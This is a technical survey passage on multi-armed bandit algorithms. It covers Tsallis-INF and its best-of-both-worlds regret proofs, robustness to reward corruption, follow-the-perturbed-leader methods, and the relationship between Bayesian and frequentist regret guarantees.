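In 2014, Yevgeny Seldin and Aleksandrs Slivkins introduced EXP3++. It starts from EXP3, which has an adversarial guarantee, and adds exploration of each arm based on the arm's estimated gap. It does not require the horizon in advance.

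Estimating the gaps is difficult. To achieve logarithmic regret, the learner should play an inferior arm with a probability of about $1/(\Delta^2t)$ in round t, or about $\ln T/\Delta^2$ times over T rounds. In the running example, this probability falls to 1 per cent by round 10,000. On average, B's estimated total loss is then 1,000 higher than A's, but importance weighting gives it a standard deviation of about 500. EXP3++ explores more to make its estimates more reliable, and Zimmert and Seldin report that this raised stochastic regret to order $(\log T)^3$. In 2017 Seldin and Gábor Lugosi reduced it to $(\log T)^2$ by estimating the gaps from unweighted losses and exploring less.

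The table shows the factors by which each bound exceeds the optimal rates, ignoring constants.

| Algorithm | Stochastic problems | Adversarial problems |
|---|---|---|
| SAO (2012) | log T · log K | $(\log T)^{3/2}\log K$ |
| EXP3++ (2014) | $(\log T)^2$ | $\sqrt{\log K}$ |
| SAPO (2016) | none | $\sqrt{\log T}$ for fixed K |
| EXP3++ (2017) | log T | $\sqrt{\log K}$ |
| Tsallis-INF | none | none |

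### Tsallis-INF

Zimmert and Seldin's algorithm uses neither tests nor added exploration. It is the INF method with a learning rate that declines over time. In round t, it chooses the probabilities that minimise

$$\sum_i p_i\hat L_{i,t-1}-2\sqrt t\,\sum_i\sqrt{p_i}.$$

This is follow the regularised leader, with the second sum as the regulariser. Apart from constants, that sum is the Tsallis entropy with power ½, and it ranges from 1, when a single arm has all the probability, to $\sqrt K$, when all arms are equally likely. Setting the derivative to zero gives

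$$p_{i,t}=\frac{t}{(\hat L_{i,t-1}-x)^2},$$

where x is the number below all the estimated losses that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A few steps of Newton's method find it. The learner then draws an arm and updates its importance-weighted loss estimates, exactly as in EXP3.

The next table compares this inverse-square decline with EXP3's exponential one. It shows the probability of playing B in the running example if the estimates equalled the true average losses.

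| Round | B's excess loss | Tsallis-INF | EXP3 with a declining rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 5.7% | 13% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 0.01% | about $10^{-24}$% |

Tsallis-INF reduces B's probability sooner but continues to sample it for longer. Once A has nearly all the probability, B's share is close to $t/(\Delta t)^2 = 1/(\Delta^2t)$. This is the exploration rate required for logarithmic regret, and the algorithm reaches it without estimating Δ. In the same noise-free approximation, its regret is about 28 after 10,000 rounds and 71 after a million, compared with 83 and 833 for EXP3 tuned to each horizon. Noise raises all these figures.

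With the power ½, the probability of choosing an arm depends on the square of its gap. For any other power, Zimmert and Seldin's analysis requires adjusting the regulariser for each arm, using gaps that the learner doesn't know.

### One bound, two guarantees

Tsallis-INF incurs regret because it reacts to noisy estimates and because its regulariser pushes it to spread plays across the arms. Lee and Orabona (2025) give a short proof in *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Proof for Tsallis-INF without Fenchel Conjugates* that bounds both sources of regret by the same quantity.

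1. In round t, noise in arm i's estimate adds at most order $p_i^{3/2}\hat\ell_i^{\,2}/\sqrt t$ to regret. The estimate is at most $1/p_i$ and is non-zero with probability $p_i$, so this averages to at most order $\sqrt{p_i/t}$.
2. The regulariser's strength grows by order $1/\sqrt t$ per round, and its cost is this increase times $\sum_i\sqrt{p_i}-1$. Since $\sqrt{p_j}\le1$ for any arm j, the cost is at most of order $\sum_{i\ne j}\sqrt{p_i/t}$.
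3. Arm j can be left out of the noise term too. Subtracting the same amount from every arm's estimate doesn't change the probabilities, so whenever the learner plays arm j, the proof subtracts j's observed loss from all the estimates. Arm j's own estimate becomes $\ell_j(1/p_j-1)$, which is close to zero when the learner nearly always plays j.

For any choice of arm j, the result is

$$\bar R_T\le B\sum_{t=1}^T\sum_{i\ne j}\mathbb E\left[\sqrt{\frac{p_{i,t}}{t}}\right].$$

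Lee and Orabona get B = 16, for a version with a regulariser twice as strong.

Against an adversary, the probabilities could be anything, but the square roots of K − 1 of them add up to at most $\sqrt{K-1}$. Since $\sum_t1/\sqrt t$ is at most $2\sqrt T$, regret is at most $2B\sqrt{(K-1)T}$.

On a stochastic problem, let j be the best arm. Regret then also satisfies an identity, $\bar R_T=\sum_t\sum_i\Delta_i\mathbb E[p_{i,t}]$. Write regret as $2\bar R_T-\bar R_T$, apply the bound to the first part and the identity to the second:

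$$\bar R_T\le\sum_{t=1}^T\sum_{i\ne j}\mathbb E\left[2B\sqrt{\frac{p_{i,t}}{t}}-\Delta_ip_{i,t}\right].$$

The expression in brackets cannot be large, because for any positive a and b

$$a\sqrt p-bp=\frac{a^2}{4b}-b\left(\sqrt p-\frac{a}{2b}\right)^2\le\frac{a^2}{4b}.$$

With $a=2B/\sqrt t$ and $b=\Delta_i$, each term is at most $B^2/(\Delta_it)$. Since $\sum_t1/t\le1+\ln T$,

$$\bar R_T\le B^2\sum_{i:\Delta_i>0}\frac{1+\ln T}{\Delta_i}.$$

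The first bound grows like $\sqrt T$ only if the learner keeps playing inferior arms often. On a stochastic problem, those plays would produce regret proportional to T, which the first bound rules out.

Lee and Orabona accept large constants to keep the proof short. Zimmert and Seldin's bounds are $4\sqrt{KT}+1$ for any adversary, or about 567 in the two-arm game, and about 545 for the running example. They improve the leading terms by importance-weighting only each loss's difference from ½. If the learner plays arm i, its estimate is $(\ell_i-\tfrac12)/p_i+\tfrac12$; otherwise it is ½. Arms that are very rarely played keep the ordinary estimate. The weighted part is at most half as large as before, which cuts the worst-case noise to about a quarter. The leading term becomes $2\sqrt{KT}$ in the adversarial bound and $\sum_i\ln T/\Delta_i$ in the stochastic one. In the running example the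 stochastic leading term is 92, but the lower-order terms bring the full bound to about 680.

### Between the two extremes

The stochastic half of the proof needs only a lower bound on regret, so it also works when the identity holds approximately. Zimmert and Seldin therefore define a self-bounding condition. An environment satisfies it if there are gaps $\Delta_i$ and a constant C ≥ 0 such that, at the end of the game,

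$$\bar R_T\ge\sum_{t=1}^T\sum_i\Delta_i\,P(A_t=i)-C.$$

Stochastic problems satisfy this condition with C = 0. Environments in which all means move together while the gaps stay fixed also satisfy it with C = 0, which is why Tsallis-INF did so well in the alternating phases where UCB1 and Thompson sampling failed. If an adversary corrupts the rewards of such an environment by a total of C, the condition holds with 2C in place of C. Any environment satisfies the condition if the constant is large enough.

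To handle C, the proof subtracts only a share λ of the regret, with 0 < λ ≤ 1. The same maximisation then gives

$$\bar R_T\le\frac{B^2L}{\lambda}+\lambda C,\qquad L=\sum_{i:\Delta_i>0}\frac{1+\ln T}{\Delta_i}.$$

For small C, setting λ = 1 gives a regret bound of a logarithmic term plus C. For larger C, the best λ is $B\sqrt{L/C}$, which gives a bound of $2B\sqrt{CL}$. Masoudian and Seldin derive the stochastic and adversarial guarantees from a single optimisation problem. Their bound reaches the adversarial rate once C is about $(K-1)T/\sum_i(1/\Delta_i)$. With two arms this threshold is ΔT, or 1,000 in the running example, which is enough corruption to cancel the gap in every round.

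The condition also covers duelling bandits, in which the learner picks two arms and sees only which one wins. The learner can run two copies of Tsallis-INF, one to pick each arm. An arm's chance of winning depends on what the other copy plays, but the gaps between the arms' chances stay fixed, so both copies have logarithmic regret if one arm is best.

Seldin and Slivkins studied a harder case, in which the number of altered observations may grow in proportion to time as long as no gap shrinks by more than half. EXP3++ keeps polylogarithmic regret in this case. Zimmert and Seldin found an error in their earlier proof for Tsallis-INF and left open whether that algorithm does too.

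### What no algorithm can guarantee

Auer and Chiang proved that a learner with low regret on stochastic problems risks rare but very large regret against an adversary. Suppose the learner's regret is at most of order $(\log T)^\beta$, for some β < 2, on stochastic problems with two arms and a gap of 1/8. Then for any α < 1 and ε > 0, if the game is long enough, some oblivious adversary causes regret of order $T^\alpha$ with probability at least of order $T^{-\varepsilon}$.

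1. One arm always pays ½, and the other succeeds with probability 3/8. Divide the game into phases, each three times as long as the one before, starting with $T^\alpha$ rounds. The number of phases is of order log T.
2. The learner plays the risky arm at most about $(\log T)^\beta$ times in total. In at least one phase it therefore plays that arm only about $(\log T)^{\beta-1}$ times on average, which is much less than log T.
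3. From the start of that phase, raise the risky arm's success probability to 5/8. With so few plays, the learner misses the change throughout the phase with probability of at least order $T^{-\varepsilon}$.
4. If it does, it loses an average of 1/8 per round for the whole phase. The steady arm was better in all the earlier phases, but together they lasted at most half as long, so their gains cannot make up for this.

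If the learner notices the change and switches arms, its regret can be negative. On average, this can offset the rare runs with very high regret, so SAPO and Tsallis-INF can still have low pseudo-regret. An adaptive adversary can prevent this by lowering the risky arm's success probability again as soon as the learner plays it more than expected, and expected regret then grows almost in proportion to T. SAO avoids this by exploring more. Its stochastic regret is of order $(\log T)^2$, the lowest power of log T compatible with a high-probability regret bound of order $\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors.

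Tsallis-INF's constant on stochastic problems is a smaller limitation. For means near ½, its leading term is within a factor of 2 of the Lai–Robbins bound, which is close to $\ln T/(2\Delta)$. The gap is much larger when rewards are rare. With success rates of 0.02 and 0.01, its regret guarantee is 100 ln T, compared with 3.2 ln T for KL-UCB. Zimmert and Seldin left open whether an algorithm could remove even the factor of 2 without weakening its adversarial guarantee.

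Their proof also assumed a single best arm. The bound can leave out only one arm, so if two arms tie for best, one of them remains. Its gap is zero, so it has no $-\Delta_ip_i$ term to offset $\sqrt{p_i/t}$, and its terms could add up to order $\sqrt T$. Zhang (2026), in *Achieving Minimax-Optimal First-Order and Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret*, credits Shinji Ito with removing the assumption for Tsallis-INF in 2021, and Jin and colleagues with extending this to other regularisers in 2023.

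Zimmert and Seldin cite a 2018 proof by Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues that no algorithm achieves the optimal rates in both stochastic and adversarial environments when the learner explores freely and only has to name the best arm at the end.

### Follow the perturbed leader

Follow-the-perturbed-leader methods randomise without calculating probabilities. In each round, the learner draws independent noise $r_i$ for every arm and plays the arm with the smallest

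$$\hat L_{i,t-1}-\frac{r_i}{\eta_t}.$$

The learner still needs the chosen arm's probability to weight its loss. Lee, Honda and colleagues (2024), in *Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader with Fréchet-type Tail Distributions*, use geometric resampling. After playing an arm, the learner keeps drawing fresh noise until the same arm is selected again. If the arm has probability p, this takes 1/p draws on average, so the number of draws can replace 1/p in the estimate. An arm with probability 0.01 takes 100 draws on average, but the learner rarely plays it, so the average over all arms is only K draws per round.

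The noise distribution determines how quickly the learner abandons a poor arm. Gumbel noise, whose upper tail shrinks exponentially, reproduces EXP3's probabilities exactly. Kim and Tewari (2019) proved in *On the Optimality of Perturbations in Stochastic and Adversarial Multi-armed Bandit Problems* that no noise distribution reproduces the probabilities given by Tsallis entropy in general. They conjectured that any noise achieving $\sqrt{KT}$ regret would need a heavier, Fréchet-type tail, which shrinks polynomially. Honda and colleagues showed in 2023 that one such distribution achieves this regret and also gives logarithmic regret on stochastic problems. Its noise exceeds a large value x with probability about $1/x^2$, so an arm with an excess loss of D is chosen with probability about $1/(\eta_tD)^2$, the same inverse-square pattern as in Tsallis-INF. Lee and colleagues extended the result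 to a family of distributions that includes the Pareto.

In *Revisiting Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader with Unbounded Perturbations in Bandit Problems*, Lee and Ito (2025) found numerical evidence that, with two arms, the Tsallis-INF regulariser may correspond exactly to symmetric Fréchet-type noise. They also proved a best-of-both-worlds guarantee for such noise in the two-armed setting. With more arms, they found a case in which symmetric noise violates a condition that the standard proof requires.

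Thompson sampling with normal draws has the same basic form. Kim and Tewari write each draw as the arm's average reward plus $Z/\sqrt n$, where $Z$ is standard normal noise and $n$ is the number of times the arm has been played. This noise shrinks as the learner plays the arm, whereas the adversarial methods use the same noise scale for every arm. The adversarial methods also use importance-weighted totals, which cover the same rounds for all arms, while Thompson sampling averages each arm's rewards over only the rounds in which that arm was played.

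These differences disappear with full feedback. Every arm then has $t$ observations, and multiplying each draw by $t$ gives the arm's total reward plus $\sqrt t\,Z$. Gopalan (2013), in *Thompson Sampling for Online Learning with Linear Experts*, used this connection to prove, without assuming stochastic rewards, that a version of Thompson sampling has regret of order $\sqrt T$. Thompson sampling's weakness against adversaries therefore comes from how it handles missing observations, not from its randomisation.

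The noise can also have too narrow a range. In an example from Kim and Tewari, rewards are normal with means of 1 and 0, and Z is uniform between −1 and 1. Suppose the better arm has one play with a reward of −1, and the other has nine plays with an average of 1/3. The better arm's score then lies between −2 and 0 and the other's between 0 and 2/3, so the learner never returns to the better arm. Multiplying the noise by slightly more than $\sqrt{2\ln T}$ solves the problem. The learner then scores each arm by a random point in its confidence interval instead of the upper end, and its regret bound has the same order as UCB1's.

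### Adapting to more than two environments

Zhang's algorithm, from October 2026, adds a third guarantee, adversarial regret of order $\sqrt{KL^*}+K$, where $L^*$ is the best arm's total loss. It keeps regret of order $\sum_i\log T/\Delta_i$ on stochastic problems with a single best arm. If the best of two arms loses in 1 per cent of 10,000 rounds, $\sqrt{KL^*}$ is about 14, compared with 141 for $\sqrt{KT}$. The algorithm does not need $L^*$ or the horizon as input. An earlier algorithm by Pogodin and Lattimore had an extra factor of log T in the $\sqrt{KL^*}$ term.

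Tsallis-INF's standard analysis does not adapt in this way because rarely played arms add too much noise. If an arm with a probability of 0.0001 has a loss of 1, it adds only 0.0001 to the learner's expected loss, but its noise term is proportional to the square root, 0.01. Zhang's algorithm first calculates Tsallis-INF's probabilities $x_i$, then plays arm i with probability

$$q_i=\max\left\{\frac{x_i}{Z}-4\eta_t\sqrt{x_i},\;0\right\},$$

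where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This takes proportionally more from rare arms and temporarily stops playing the rarest. An arm left out gains no estimated loss while the others do, so its probability can recover. The loss estimates use implicit exploration, as in EXP3-IX, and the learning rate is $1/\sqrt{K+\text{the learner's losses so far}}$, so it falls slowly when losses are low.

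*Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits* (Zhao and Tan, 2026) extends the regularised approach to linear bandits, where achieving the lowest long-run regret can require playing a poor but informative arm. With finitely many arms, its algorithm comes within a factor of order $\log K$ of that lowest regret and keeps regret of order $\sqrt{dT\log K}$ against an adversary. Previously, only a test-and-switch algorithm had come close to the best long-run constant while also protecting against adversaries.

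They also show that informative arms give limited protection against corruption. In some problems, learning which arm is best adds little regret when the data are uncorrupted, however small the smallest gap $\Delta_{\min}$ is. Yet an adversary with a corruption budget of $C$ can force any learner to incur regret of at least order $\min\{\sqrt T,\sqrt{C/\Delta_{\min}}\}$ when $C$ and $T$ are large enough.

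## How are Bayesian and frequentist guarantees related?

The lowest regret that a learner can guarantee on every reward sequence equals the Bayesian regret of the best learner under the hardest prior. A proof about Bayesian learners can therefore show what is achievable against an adversary. But the equality holds only for the best learner in each setting, so it does not imply that Thompson sampling has the guarantees of EXP3.

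### The minimax theorem

A frequentist guarantee implies a Bayesian one. With two arms and 10,000 rounds, EXP3's regret is at most 167 on every sequence, so its average regret is at most 167 under every prior. The reverse does not hold, because average regret can be low even when regret is very high in an environment with little prior weight.

A learner's performance under one prior is therefore not enough, but results for all priors together are. Let R(a, x) be the expected regret of learner a on a reward sequence x that an oblivious adversary has fixed in advance. A prior P is now a distribution over entire sequences, so the rewards in different rounds may depend on one another in any way. Bubeck, Koren and colleagues (2015), in *Bandit Convex Optimization*, proved that

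$$\min_a\,\sup_x\,R(a,x)\;=\;\sup_P\,\min_a\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\bigl[R(a,x)\bigr].$$

Their version applies to losses that are convex functions of the learner's choice. In *Mirror Descent and the Information Ratio*, Lattimore and György (2020) use a version that also covers K-armed bandits.

The theorem treats the bandit problem as a zero-sum game between the learner and nature, with regret as the payoff to nature. On the left, the learner commits to a randomised algorithm and nature replies with the worst sequence. On the right, nature commits to a prior and the learner replies with the best algorithm for it. Moving second is normally an advantage, so the left-hand side cannot be smaller than the right. As in a matrix game, the two sides are equal because both players can randomise and average regret is linear in each player's probabilities.

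Consider a one-round game with two arms, A and B, in which one arm pays 1 and the other pays 0. A learner that chooses by tossing a fair coin has an expected regret of ½ whichever arm pays. If each arm is equally likely to pay, every learner has an average regret of ½, so both sides of the equation are ½. Always playing A is therefore also optimal under this prior, but its regret is 1 when B pays. Solving the Bayesian problem thus gives the correct minimax regret, but the learner it produces may not guarantee that regret in the worst case.

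If for every prior some learner has Bayesian regret of at most b, then by the theorem a single learner has regret of at most b on every sequence. Proofs based on the theorem show that this learner exists without identifying it, because the Bayesian learner may be different for each prior.

Bubeck and colleagues applied this to a problem in which the arms are all the points between 0 and 1, and each round's loss is a convex function of the point played. The best published regret bound was of order $T^{5/6}$, and they showed that EXP3 on a carefully spaced grid of points achieves about $T^{2/3}$. Their Bayesian argument proved that order $\sqrt T\log T$ is possible, but did not give an algorithm for it. The result depends on convexity, because without it there could be a single good point among infinitely many points with a loss of 1, and the learner would almost surely never find it. A convex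 function cannot be low at one point without also changing at many others.

### The information ratio

To use the minimax theorem, we need a bound on Bayesian regret that holds for every prior. Russo and Van Roy's information ratio provides one. For round t it is

$$\Gamma_t=\frac{r_t^2}{I_t},$$

where $r_t$ is the expected regret of the round, given the history, and $I_t$ is the information that the round is expected to give about which arm is best. Information here means a fall in entropy, $-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$, where $p_i$ is the posterior probability that arm i is best. Entropy is ln K when all arms are equally likely to be best and 0 when the learner is certain. If the ratio is small, the learner can have high regret in a round only when it also learns a lot.

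The earlier bound of 83 for Thompson sampling with two arms relied on this ratio being at most K/2. The proof below follows *First-Order Bayesian Regret Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2019) but keeps a factor of 2 that the paper drops. In the proof, $m_i$ is the expected reward of arm i in the next round, and $m_{i|j}$ is its expected reward if arm j is the best.

1. Thompson sampling plays arm i with probability $p_i$, and this choice is independent of which arm is truly best. It therefore earns $\sum_i p_i m_i$ on average, while the best arm earns $\sum_i p_i m_{i|i}$. Hence $r=\sum_i p_i(m_{i|i}-m_i)$.
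2. The square of a sum of K numbers is at most K times the sum of their squares, so
$$r^2\le K\sum_i p_i^2\,(m_{i|i}-m_i)^2.$$
3. A play of arm i is informative to the extent that its reward depends on which arm is best. The information equals the average KL divergence between the reward distribution of arm i if arm j is best and its overall reward distribution. For rewards between 0 and 1, each divergence is at least $2(m_{i|j}-m_i)^2$. Keeping only the terms with j = i and averaging over the arm played gives
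$$I\ge 2\sum_i p_i^2\,(m_{i|i}-m_i)^2.$$
4. Comparing the last two lines gives $r^2\le (K/2)\,I$.
5. The information from all rounds cannot exceed the initial entropy, which is at most ln K. Adding up the rounds,
$$\mathrm{BR}_T\le\sqrt{T\sum_t\mathbb{E}[r_t^2]}\le\sqrt{\tfrac12 KT\ln K}.$$

This is exactly half of EXP3's bound.

After the 100 recorded rounds, the two arms have probabilities 0.93 and 0.07 of being best, so entropy has fallen from 0.69 to about 0.25. Thompson sampling's expected regret in the next round is about 0.013, so that round must yield at least 0.013², or about 0.00017, of information on average. If expected regret stayed that high, no uncertainty would remain after roughly 1,500 rounds. Averaged over the posterior, regret in the remaining 9,900 rounds is at most about 50.

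### Priors over whole reward sequences

Russo and Van Roy assumed that rewards in different rounds are independent draws from the same distribution. Bubeck and colleagues noticed that the proof does not need this assumption. None of its five steps requires fixed means, and "the best arm" can be the arm with the highest total reward over the game. The bound of $\sqrt{\tfrac12KT\ln K}$ therefore holds for every prior over reward sequences, provided Thompson sampling uses that prior.

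This makes a difference on the sequence where UCB had a regret of about 3,600. Both arms gave a reward of 0 for 1,200 rounds, after which A gave 1 and B gave 0.18. Suppose a learner's prior gives equal weight to this sequence and to its mirror image, with A and B exchanged. Thompson sampling has no regret in the first 1,200 rounds, but it also can't tell from them which sequence is the true one. It then plays an arm at random, and the reward identifies the sequence. Since it has a 1/2 chance of losing 0.82 in that round and loses nothing afterwards, its expected regret is 0.82/2 = 0.41.

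Thompson sampling's near-linear regret when all rewards rise and fall together therefore comes from its model with fixed means, not from drawing from a posterior. If the best arm changes, uncertainty keeps returning and the total information can exceed ln K. Min and Russo replace the initial entropy with an entropy rate, the average new uncertainty per round about which arm is currently best. They interpret it as the number of bits per round that someone who could see the state of the environment would need to send to tell the learner which arm to play.

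### From the information ratio to mirror descent

EXP3 belongs to a family of algorithms called mirror descent. After each round, a member of this family chooses new probabilities q that minimise

$$\eta\sum_i q_i\hat\ell_{i,t}+D(q,p_t),$$

where $\hat\ell_{i,t}$ is the estimated loss of arm i and D measures the distance from the current probabilities $p_t$. If D is the KL divergence, the solution is EXP3's update.

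Zimmert and Lattimore (2019), in *Connections Between Mirror Descent, Thompson Sampling and the Information Ratio*, kept the sampling rule of mirror descent algorithms but replaced the update with a Bayesian posterior. For K-armed bandits, this change turns EXP3 into Thompson sampling, and they proved that EXP3's regret bound of $\sqrt{2KT\ln K}$ also bounds the Bayesian regret of Thompson sampling. Both proofs relate regret to how far the probabilities move. For a Bayesian learner, the average KL divergence between successive posteriors is exactly the information gained, so its total is at most ln K. For EXP3, ln K is the distance from uniform play to always playing one arm.

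They also explained that the bound for INF was twice as large as the one from the information ratio because of ordinary importance weighting. With the shifted loss estimates that Tsallis-INF also uses, they lowered the bound for INF from $\sqrt{8KT}$ to $\sqrt{2KT}+48K$.

This transfers results from mirror descent to Bayesian learners. Lattimore and György worked in the more useful direction, turning Bayesian bounds into adversarial algorithms. Their method maintains mirror-descent probabilities. In every round, it solves an optimisation problem to choose the playing probabilities together with a formula for estimating losses, minimising the round's largest possible contribution to the regret bound. That contribution includes the regret of the play, the bias of the estimates and the regret added by reacting to noise.

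To show that this minimum is small, they apply a minimax theorem to a single round. The worst choice of losses and comparison arm becomes a prior over both, so the information ratio applies. If the ratio is at most Γ, expected regret in the round is at most $\sqrt{\Gamma I}$. The optimisation subtracts $I/\eta$ from this, and

$$\sqrt{\Gamma I}-\frac{I}{\eta}\le\frac{\eta\Gamma}{4}$$

whatever the value of I. With KL divergence as the distance, adding the starting cost gives a total of $\ln K/\eta+\eta\Gamma T/4$, which equals $\sqrt{\Gamma T\ln K}$ at the best learning rate. For Γ = K/2 this is 83 in the two-arm game, now as a guarantee for every reward sequence.

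This describes an actual algorithm, but it isn't always practical. If rewards can take any value between 0 and 1, the estimation formula has to cover infinitely many possible observations, so the optimisation problem is infinite-dimensional. Standard software can solve it when the numbers of arms and possible outcomes are finite. Knowing that a good estimator exists, Lattimore and György looked for a simple one for ordinary bandits. Using Mathematica, they found an explicit formula that gives mirror descent with INF's regulariser a regret bound of $\sqrt{2KT}$. This bound is 200 in the two-arm game, half of INF's original bound, and is lower than EXP3's bound whenever there are three or more arms.

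### Choosing a new belief in every round

Xu and Zeevi (2023), in *Bayesian Design Principles for Frequentist Sequential Learning*, developed a method that uses posteriors but does not need a prior from the user. In each round it constructs a belief about the rewards and the best arm by maximising

$$\text{expected regret}-\frac{1}{\eta}\,(\text{information gained})-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha,q).$$

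Here α contains the probability that each arm is best under the current belief, and q contains the same probabilities from the previous round. The maximizing belief is one under which the learner would lose a lot and learn little, but which stays close to its previous belief.

In the version called Adaptive Posterior Sampling (APS), the learner plays an arm, updates the constructed belief with the result, and uses the posterior probabilities for its next play. It keeps only these K probabilities from the belief, so unlike ordinary Thompson sampling, it cannot be misled by an outdated average reward.

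For yes-or-no rewards, an approximate solution has a simple formula. If the learner plays an arm that had probability p, the arm's new probability is

$$\frac{1-e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta/p}}\ \text{ after a success,}\qquad \frac{e^{\eta}-1}{e^{\eta/p}-1}\ \text{ after a failure.}$$

The other arms share the remaining probability in the same proportions as before. With η = 0.0083 and p = 0.2, a success raises the probability to 0.203 and a failure lowers it to 0.197. EXP3 would leave it at 0.2 after a success and lower it to 0.193 after a failure.

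Xu and Zeevi present the formula as a remedy for the exploding variance of importance weighting, but it only partly solves the problem. At p = 0.0001, a success raises the probability to just 0.008, whereas the original reward-based EXP3 update would raise it to nearly 1. But a failure still reduces it to practically zero.

Xu and Zeevi proved that APS has regret of at most $2\sqrt{2(K+2)T\ln K}$ on every reward sequence, or about 471 in the two-arm game. This bound is nearly three times EXP3's, so the case for APS depends on experiments. They ran four, averaging results across 100 runs and adding a small amount of forced exploration.

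| Environment | Design | Result for APS |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | 16 yes-or-no arms | lower regret than UCB1, similar to Thompson sampling |
| Adversarial | 16 arms, 2,000 rounds, rewards from the grey levels along 16 lines of a Jackson Pollock painting | lower regret than EXP3 |
| Abrupt changes | 16 yes-or-no arms with new success rates after rounds 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 | dynamic regret several times lower than EXP3's |
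| Gradual changes | 4 arms, 4,000 rounds, success rates following sine curves | lowest regret, while Thompson sampling adapted slowly and did badly |

The third experiment also included versions of UCB1, EXP3 and Thompson sampling that restarted exactly when the changes occurred. APS beat the restarted UCB1 and EXP3 and was about level with the restarted Thompson sampling, although it was not given the times of the changes.

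These results are encouraging but do not test the guarantee. In the painting experiment, the learning rates ranged from 0.1 to 5, while the theorem's rate for that problem is about 0.006. The best rate also differed between problems, and a user would not know it in advance. The painting is irregular, but nobody chose its grey levels to defeat the algorithm. UCB1 is also easy to beat on a stochastic problem because its confidence bounds are so wide. Unlike Tsallis-INF, APS has no proven logarithmic regret on stochastic problems.

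### Why the methods are still not equivalent

By the minimax theorem, Bayesian and frequentist methods are equivalent in terms of the best achievable worst-case regret. This equivalence need not hold for the particular algorithm and prior that a user has to choose.

A convenient prior is rarely the hardest one. At 10,000 rounds, the hardest gap between two yes-or-no arms is about 0.019. Under independent uniform priors, only about 6 per cent of problems have a gap between 0.01 and 0.04, so average regret mostly reflects easier problems. The hardest prior also changes with the horizon, and the theorem gives no method for finding it.

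A learner might be unable to use a prior over reward sequences even if it had the right one. Two yes-or-no arms have $2^{20{,}000}$ possible reward sequences over 10,000 rounds, a number with about 6,000 digits. Thompson sampling with fixed means needs only four counts because its model is restrictive. EXP3 needs one running total per arm and makes no assumption about how the rewards arise.

A Bayesian bound also limits only average regret, so individual runs can have much higher regret even when the prior is correct. Bubeck and Sellke proved that under some priors, Thompson sampling has regret proportional to the number of rounds T in a constant fraction of runs.

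1. For the first 4,900 rounds, A pays 1 and B pays 0.
2. After that, A always pays 0. B pays either 1 in every round or 0 in every round, with equal probability.

The learner knows all this except which of the two cases will occur. The best arm overall is B if it pays in the second phase and A otherwise. Thompson sampling therefore plays each arm half the time in the first phase and earns about 2,450. If B then pays 1, the learner soon detects this and earns about 5,100 more, for a regret of about −2,450. If B pays 0, it earns nothing more and its regret is about 2,450. Average regret is close to zero, but half of all runs have regret well above 920, the leading term of the bound that EXP3-IX meets with 99 per cent probability on any sequence.

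The equality also doesn't capture the lower regret possible on easy problems. Both of its sides grow like $\sqrt{KT}$, whereas regret on a fixed stochastic problem can grow like $\ln T$, so Thompson sampling's logarithmic bounds needed separate proofs.
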